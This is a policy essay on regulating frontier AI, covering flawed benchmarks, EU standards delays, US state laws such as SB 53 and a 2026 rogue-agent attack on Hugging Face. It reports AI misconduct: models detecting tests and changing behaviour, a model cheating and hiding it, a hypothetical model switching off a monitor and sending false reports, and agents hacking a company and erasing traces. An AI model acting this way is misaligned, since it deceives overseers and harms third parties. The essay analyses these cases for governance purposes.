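Some benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models, contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing one widely used set of programming tasks with another, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A partly automated review judged 200 of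 the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a team of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete solutions. The best models had scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks by either count, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, but 42% of the problems had errors. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which would be an awkward arrangement for a test with legal force. Evaluators of biological risk have a harder job, since they cannot check a model's answer by building the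 weapon.

Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple formula:

score = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality and *ξ* is systematic bias, which arises, for example, when test questions leak into the training data. The last term is random noise *ε* divided by *B*, the validity of the benchmark. If *ε* has variance σ², this term has variance σ²/*B*², so halving the validity quadruples the noise variance.

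A test question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. If developers or their models can predict the question to a degree *z* between 0 and 1, the question keeps only 1 − *z* of its power to tell models apart. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and few experts can write them.

This is a theoretical model, and the evidence on how scarce such experts are comes from micro1, a data vendor. The analysis also concerns how well a benchmark ranks the leading AI models against each other, whereas a regulator may only need to know whether an AI model has crossed a fixed line, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Questions that test for that line stay informative however good the leading models become, as long as nobody leaks them or trains a model to pass them.

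### Models that recognise a test

Every test relies on the assumption that its subject behaves much the same way elsewhere. Volkswagen broke this assumption with diesel cars whose software detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only then. An AI model can come to do something similar without any engineer intending it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release for the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, warns that some models can distinguish evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

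Ordinary training to improve capabilities also seems to make models reason more about the situation they are in. OpenAI observed this in o3, one of its reasoning models, and in newer models during reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI adds that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave.

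METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It found this fairly reassuring, because a company that catches crude misconduct would probably catch something worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer violations usually mean that a rule is working, but here they could also mean that the monitoring has stopped working, and an inspector cannot tell the difference with an outside test before release.

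A law requiring developers to report how aware their models are of being tested would be premature. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated. For example, a model that scored high for showing in its behaviour that it had spotted a test might not score high for registering the test internally or for reacting to safety-related wording. A developer could therefore comply by reporting whichever measure gave the lowest figure. The study recommends naming the measure used and rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests.

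### Europe's missing standards

In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's harmonised standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts a text, consults the public and seeks consensus among its experts. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if so, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in a more complicated and expensive way.

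The standards were due in August 2025, but by that spring CEN and CENELEC expected them in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the standards and the limited resources of the organisations writing them. He also says that agreement comes slowly because JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and that the Commission asked for standards in areas that have no established state of the art.

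Only the last of these causes of delay is a lack of scientific knowledge. Smith also mentions the European cement standard, which has been under revision for more than a decade even though engineers understand cement very well. Better research on AI would remove only one of the committee's causes of delay.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their objection matters because whoever drafts a standard partly decides how much risk is acceptable. An organisation that complained to the European Ombudsman had already questioned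 the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

The Commission then missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes the trade group Chamber of Progress, which argued that companies deserved "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed companies' duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and their duties for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

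### A code instead of a standard

The Omnibus left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, although these had no harmonised standards either. The AI Act had provided for a code of practice as a substitute for the standards. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to chair the drafting, and they consulted close to a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society. They began in autumn 2024 and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties took effect.

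The Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but signing does not give the presumption of conformity that following a standard would. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risk, and it supplies several of the missing parts of an enforceable duty. Developers who sign must assess four hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also calls for rigorous evaluations and, with some exceptions, independent external evaluators.

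The Code asks each developer to define its own measurable tiers of risk, explain why they are appropriate and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can question that reasoning. The experts finished the Code in less than a year partly because they did not need dozens of national bodies to agree, and partly because they let the companies set the most difficult numbers. Leaving those numbers to the companies was probably the only honest choice in 2025, since nobody could have defended a common figure. But two developers can therefore follow the same Code with different ideas of acceptable risk.

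### Basel II and the models supervisors could not check

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) observes that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to assess whether a system is transparent. Bank supervisors got into a similar position with Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Some banks set their own risk figures under the agreement, and they knew more than their supervisors did.

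Before Basel II, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and held capital worth 8% of the result. An ordinary company loan of €1 million had a weight of 100%, so it required €80,000 of capital. Basel II allowed large banks to estimate the risk with their own statistical models if their supervisor approved. If a bank's model gave the same loan a weight of 50%, the requirement fell to €40,000. This gave the bank a financial reason to prefer an optimistic model, and its supervisor had to find any flaws in a system that the bank's specialists had built.

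Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) that the models German banks used for regulation underestimated how many borrowers would default. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The Basel Committee, which wrote the agreement, reported in 2013 that differences between banks' methods could move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

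Basel II was not solely to blame for the 2008 financial crisis, since the United States had hardly begun to apply it. The comparison also makes regulating AI look easier than it is. Some borrowers default every year, so a supervisor can eventually compare a bank's predictions with what happened, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes against which to check a forecast of catastrophic risk.

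The Basel Committee tightened its rules without waiting for better models. It added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure that doesn't depend on the models. In 2017 it agreed on a floor, so that a bank's own calculations can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Although both limits are crude, a supervisor can check them.

### What law can demand in the meantime

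Supporters of early AI legislation similarly argue that a statute can require disclosure, testing and caution long before anyone can measure catastrophic risk properly.

Disclosure rules depend least on the quality of the tests. A law can require developers to report how they tested a model, what went wrong and how uncertain the results are. A regulator who received only the 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be worse informed than one who received all three estimates and a description of the cheating.

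A duty to test also makes sense while tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, if regulators treat success and failure differently. If a model guides a novice through a dangerous step, it has shown the ability, and that result can trigger a duty to add safeguards. If it fails, the regulator has learned much less and should not certify the model as safe. Reuel and colleagues warn that licensing based on unreliable evaluations may create a false sense of security and fail to keep dangerous products off the market.

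A cautious rule counts uncertainty against the developer. For instance, a law could require regulators to act on the upper end of a confidence interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that upper end would be 40 hours under METR's standard method, but 11,400 hours if METR discarded the cheating attempts. Hardly any frontier model could pass if regulators used figures like the second one. Past a certain point, a cautious rule based on poor measurements amounts to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly.

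Legal demands can also lead people to invent measurements. Paul and Nandy turned the AI Act's vague requirements into 43 automatic checks, each with a declared and justified threshold. Bias in generated text has no natural unit, so they chose eight measurable features of the text. Their software changes only the demographic details in a request and checks whether those features of the answer change. In trials on two company systems, the checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with roughly 75% less work. Two trials run by the method's own inventors are weak evidence, and a chatbot that gives financial advice is far from posing a catastrophic risk. Still, Paul and Nandy would have had little reason to build these checks if the Act had not required companies to meet its standards.

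JTC 21 shows the limits of this effect, since the Commission's request was also a legal demand and the standards are still late. Funding may help more than another deadline. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies invest too little in good benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to others, and they call for sustained public or quasi-public funding. They propose keeping the test questions secret and changing them continually, while making the procedures for writing and scoring them public.

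## What frontier AI laws now require and what they leave to developers

US state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure, which makes sense while tests of AI models remain poor. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. None limits what a model may be able to do. The EU AI Act goes further on paper by letting officials inspect a model and order it off the market. Frontier developers therefore have legal duties, but they still decide much of what those duties require.

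### The duties and their start dates

The three state laws cover nearly the same companies. All define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can't avoid the laws by moving, because they apply if people in those states can use its models. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

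| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
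| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | None, though the Code calls for external evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

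SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the levels of risk at which the developer will act, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must include the results of their safety assessments in this report.

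California's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and may not retaliate if they go to the authorities. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, explains that once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the Attorney General can sue over the other duties. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

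Illinois is the first state to require audits. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Auditors check whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

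The audit duty also does not start until almost 18 months after the Governor signed the law in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists only two duties that begin in January 2027: filing a statement of ownership and contacts, and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If time horizons keep doubling at the rates given earlier, they will grow roughly 7-fold to 22-fold between the signing and the start of the audit duty.

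The GW Regulatory Studies Center regards the California, New York and Illinois laws as a coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York an office to oversee developers, and Illinois the audit. It thinks that together they move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's.

The European rules are backed by much stronger enforcement powers, however. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

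### How "trust but verify" works

SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed principles based on "trust but verify". Because developers hold most of the technical expertise, the state lets them decide how to assess and manage their own risks, but requires them to publish those decisions and follow them. A large developer can therefore break the law by failing to follow its own framework, even if no statute mentions the safeguard it neglected.

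Officials also collect evidence for later legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes this as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, since companies must supply the information for the next law under the first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

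A vague promise is hard to break. Suppose one developer writes that it will apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk", while another writes that two named officers must approve any internal use of a model that can find unknown software flaws. If both companies start using such a model internally without much thought, the second has plainly violated its framework, while the first can argue for years that it complied. A careful company lawyer will therefore recommend the vaguer wording. Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

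Verification is also the weaker part of California's law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors and doesn't require the third-party audits that the earlier SB 1047 would have. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

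Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises the expert group's warnings that adverse events are hard to define and that governments need enough staff to monitor reports of them. The group also advised against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as the number of employees, because these may miss important companies. SB 53 nonetheless uses a revenue threshold, so a laboratory with rich investors but little revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

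SB 53 also contributes a little to research. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform that would give more researchers access to computing power.

### An incident from discovery to penalty

An invented example shows how SB 53 would work. A large developer is using an unreleased model to maintain its own software. On 2 March, an automatic monitor flags something odd in the model's logs. An engineer investigates on 9 March and finds that the model has been switching off a security monitor and sending staff false status reports to hide this. Nobody has been hurt.

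The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The statute recognises four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a model against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

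The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

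Only the fourth kind fits the case. The company's lawyers must judge whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which, as the previous section explained, nobody can reliably measure. If they decide it did not, the company files no report, and OES has no obvious way to learn that the question arose.

If they decide that it did, the company has 15 days from discovery to report the incident. The law does not define "discover", according to Mondaq's guide. The report is due on 17 March if the 15 days run from the monitor's alert, or on 24 March if they run from the engineer's finding. An imminent risk of death or serious injury would shorten the limit to 24 hours. In New York or Illinois, the company would ordinarily have 72 hours once those states' reporting duties begin.

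The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, OES must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the names.

If the company never files a report and an employee on the safety team tells the Attorney General, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. If the company had also promised in its framework that a person would check the model's logs every day, and nobody did, that would be a separate violation with its own penalty. Without that promise, the week-long delay in reading the alert would probably not violate SB 53.

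### What the first year's incident reports missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack killed nobody. The law's fourth category seems closer, since the agents tried to erase traces of what they had done, according to *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). But that category's wording leaves a great deal to judgement, and the attack began inside an evaluation.

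The first American law on frontier safety did not require a developer to tell anyone after a group of its AI agents spent days breaking into another company's systems, which is hard to defend. The law requires a report only when there is bodily harm or a strong sign of catastrophe, so it excludes most of the near misses that officials could learn from. Aviation regulators collect reports of near collisions so that they can learn from them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They are friendly critics. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic.

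OpenAI disclosed the attack to both European regulators and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One weakness is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The July attack involved two models, one of which OpenAI had already released. If both had been unreleased, the company would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack.

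SB 53 covers some internal use of models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send OES a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. Illinois requires a similar framework, which must cover security for the weights of unreleased models.

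These duties give officials periodic but slow updates on what happens inside a company. Agents can complete an attack within days, while the next summary may be almost three months away. The public learns even less, because a developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called on California to strengthen its laws by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reproduces the statement). The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but a definition based so narrowly on one incident could easily miss future incidents of a different kind.

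### What a law can add to research

Researchers cannot compel a company to cooperate, so they depend on it for the facts. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that OpenAI decided whether they could investigate, when, and what they could examine. He wants developers to report incidents during internal testing and to preserve the logs.

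A government can compel a company to disclose private information, though not instantly. At the end of September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry and that 15 other states have asked OpenAI for information about the attack. In November, Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, while the company said it was engaging constructively.

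Law can also put competitors on equal terms. A developer that delays a model for two months of extra testing may lose customers to one that does not, even if the tests are based on good research. If every developer has to run the tests, a cautious company loses less ground to its rivals. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 although it would have preferred a federal law, arguing that AI development would not wait for Washington to agree. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws.

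Such support probably means both that companies value common rules and that the rules require little beyond what companies already do. But even a rule that copies current practice stops a company from quietly abandoning that practice when a competitor pulls ahead. The states have also tried to avoid duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, although Congress may still override the state laws altogether.

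Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful when no inspector is watching. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) stresses that OpenAI chose the model's abilities, the evaluation's goals and which safeguards to leave off. A technical report can establish that OpenAI made those choices, but only a court or a regulator can hold the company legally responsible for them.

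### Whether existing law is enough

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. News outlets report that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, old legal tools that are not specific to AI, so the case is a good test of the view that ordinary law can handle frontier risk. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

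The suit asks the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This is more than SB 53 requires. The older, general ban on unfair business practices is broader than the new law in at least this case. That supports those who distrust technology-specific statutes, because the general ban didn't require anyone to predict in 2025 what an agent would do in 2026.

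The penalty is small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, and Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would total $200,000. Courts may count violations differently, but the order to improve safeguards matters far more than the money.

Relying on such suits has other limits. Bonta filed this one four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. A judge without technical training will have to decide what adequate containment means, probably with the help of experts who disagree. OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. This objection is no defence if the allegations are true, but case-by-case enforcement does bind the defendant first and leave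 its competitors to guess what the law requires of them. Above all, the suit depends on an attack that another company noticed and that did limited damage.

The EU's technology commissioner maintained in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient. The Act's provisions lend this view some support. The Act covers more models than the American laws do, and the AI Office can examine a model without waiting for an accident and threaten a fine large enough to worry the richest companies.

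As far as is publicly known, however, the Commission has not yet taken a decision against any provider of a general-purpose model. That doesn't show that the Act has failed, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers were only about two months old when the commissioner spoke. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took about two years to get from its first formal case to its first fine. But until the AI Act is enforced, it can't be shown to be sufficient either. The rules also have gaps. Developers who follow the Code of Practice set their own risk tiers, and the Act exempts testing before release, a stage at which the July attack showed that models can be dangerous. The Act may well prove to be the strongest of these laws, but the commissioner's claim was premature.

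The legislators who wrote the American laws are less confident. On 4 September 2026 Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety pact with independent verification. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they insisted that a pact would not replace government action. But they also expected AI to advance faster than governments were acting, and they appealed to the companies because the companies had the technical expertise.

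## The case that scientists should lead, and its historical precedents

Wiener, Bores and Didech turned to the developers for their expertise. Legislators could instead turn to scientists, who know many of the same things and have less commercial interest in the outcome. Chehadé, an investor who once ran ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, made this case in April 2024. He thought the AI Act might be out of date by the time it took effect, and that companies competing for billions would give safety a low priority. He also pointed out that governments and businesses are the two groups most in need of guardrails, since either could use AI to watch or influence the public.

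### The argument and its two forms

The argument runs as follows:

1. Only researchers understand AI systems well enough to judge how they might develop.
2. Keeping these systems under control is an unsolved technical problem, and no statute can solve it.
3. Governments are too slow to write good rules, and companies have too much money at stake.
4. Researchers should therefore set the guardrails, companies should adopt them voluntarily, and governments should enforce them only when necessary.

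Chehadé proposes starting with a conference of no more than two dozen scientists from all the main countries that develop advanced AI. The public would need to trust that the scientists were free from commercial and geopolitical pressure.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. If control is an unsolved technical problem, legislators need researchers to solve it, but somebody still has to decide what companies may do in the meantime. A parliament that doesn't know how to make a model controllable can still forbid a company to build it. The complaint about governments and companies supports scientific leadership only by ruling out the alternatives, and gives no reason to think that scientists would be quick or impartial.

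The strong form of the argument is that scientists should decide what is safe enough and everyone else should carry out their decision. The weak form is that scientists should supply the tools, such as threat models, tests and safeguards, while public authorities choose the acceptable level of risk and make companies comply with it. Chehadé's proposal is closer to the strong form, because governments would base their laws on a framework that scientists had already written.

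The weak form is already common practice. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised to attract public and private investment in safety research. Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with administrative support from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A campaign for international "red lines" would reverse Chehadé's order. Its signatories suggest that nations could draft the prohibitions, scientists could publish standards for verifying them, and a binding treaty could follow, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

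### What the biologists agreed at Asilomar

Chehadé says his order has worked before, for DNA research, nuclear weapons and the internet. The DNA case is the best documented. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and some worried they might accidentally create a new disease.

In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers largely respected it.

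The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the work. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, along with officials, company representatives and 16 journalists. Public interest groups took no part, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that scientists should design containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They defined four levels of containment.

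| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect very little harm | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism should be no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened host organisms |
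| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated waste, hosts that tests show cannot grow outside the laboratory |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. Scientists were to put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

Biologists had the new idea of breeding weakened host bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected this to make recombinant DNA experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Legislators were unlikely to have thought of it, and Asilomar deserves its reputation as an example of scientists supplying the means of control.

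### How the guidelines got their force

The Asilomar recommendations became binding through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research. Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that an NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted draft rules that December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then invited scientists and members of the public to criticise the draft and sent the committee further questions. He announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, according to Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes them as a formal version of the Asilomar report.

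Binding rules came almost 23 months after Berg's letter. California needed about as long between the first draft of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, so putting scientists in charge did not produce them any faster. The biologists' advantage was the moratorium, which kept the most worrying experiments on hold while people argued about the rules.

The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, although other federal agencies soon adopted them. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wanted every researcher to follow them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Many private companies complied voluntarily. The guidelines did not apply to Genentech, the biotechnology company that Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded two months before they came out.

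Anyone who wants to copy Asilomar for AI faces a serious enforcement problem. A public funder could discipline university biologists by threatening their grants, but frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers. Threatening grants would now restrain academics but not the companies that train the most powerful models.

Scientists did not have the last word on university research either. When Harvard planned new DNA experiments, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work and appointed a board to study it. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a community worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The city council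 adopted these recommendations in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The Cambridge board is good evidence against the claim that only researchers know enough to decide. Laypeople could not have designed the containment, but they could judge it once specialists had explained it. They could also learn from open laboratories and published research, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is confidential.

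The NIH committee also brought in non-scientists. It began with 14 scientists, asked for two lay members in 1976, and by the end of 1978 had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From then on the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, far faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Most of the changes relaxed the rules, partly because experts had concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it dangerous. AI rules might have to get stricter as models improve, and companies will oppose that much more strongly than biologists opposed looser rules.

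Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls an angry struggle in town meetings, courts and legislatures that took about five years to settle. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, and that nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can organise caution, but we can't tell from it whether their rules would have stopped a disaster, a limit its admirers seldom mention.

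### Pugwash and the treaties

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Chehadé credits the meetings that followed with laying the foundations for the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says they also influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Both writers want similar meetings on AI, which gives them a reason to be generous about Pugwash's influence. Still, the Nobel Committee awarded the 1995 Peace Prize to the Pugwash conferences and their co-founder Joseph Rotblat.

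The test ban shows what Pugwash could and couldn't do. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how to detect secret underground explosions. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, scientists from both countries proposed sealed seismic stations that would work without foreign staff, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to President Kennedy. The governments still wanted some inspections on the ground, but the Soviets offered two or three a year and the Americans insisted on at least seven. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground testing legal.

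The scientists had helped with a technical question and kept a channel open between hostile states, but they could not settle how much each government would trust the other. They did not stop the arms race, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 6,000 when Pugwash began to about 70,000 in 1986. Governments also remained free to leave the treaties, and the United States withdrew from the one on missile defence in 2002.

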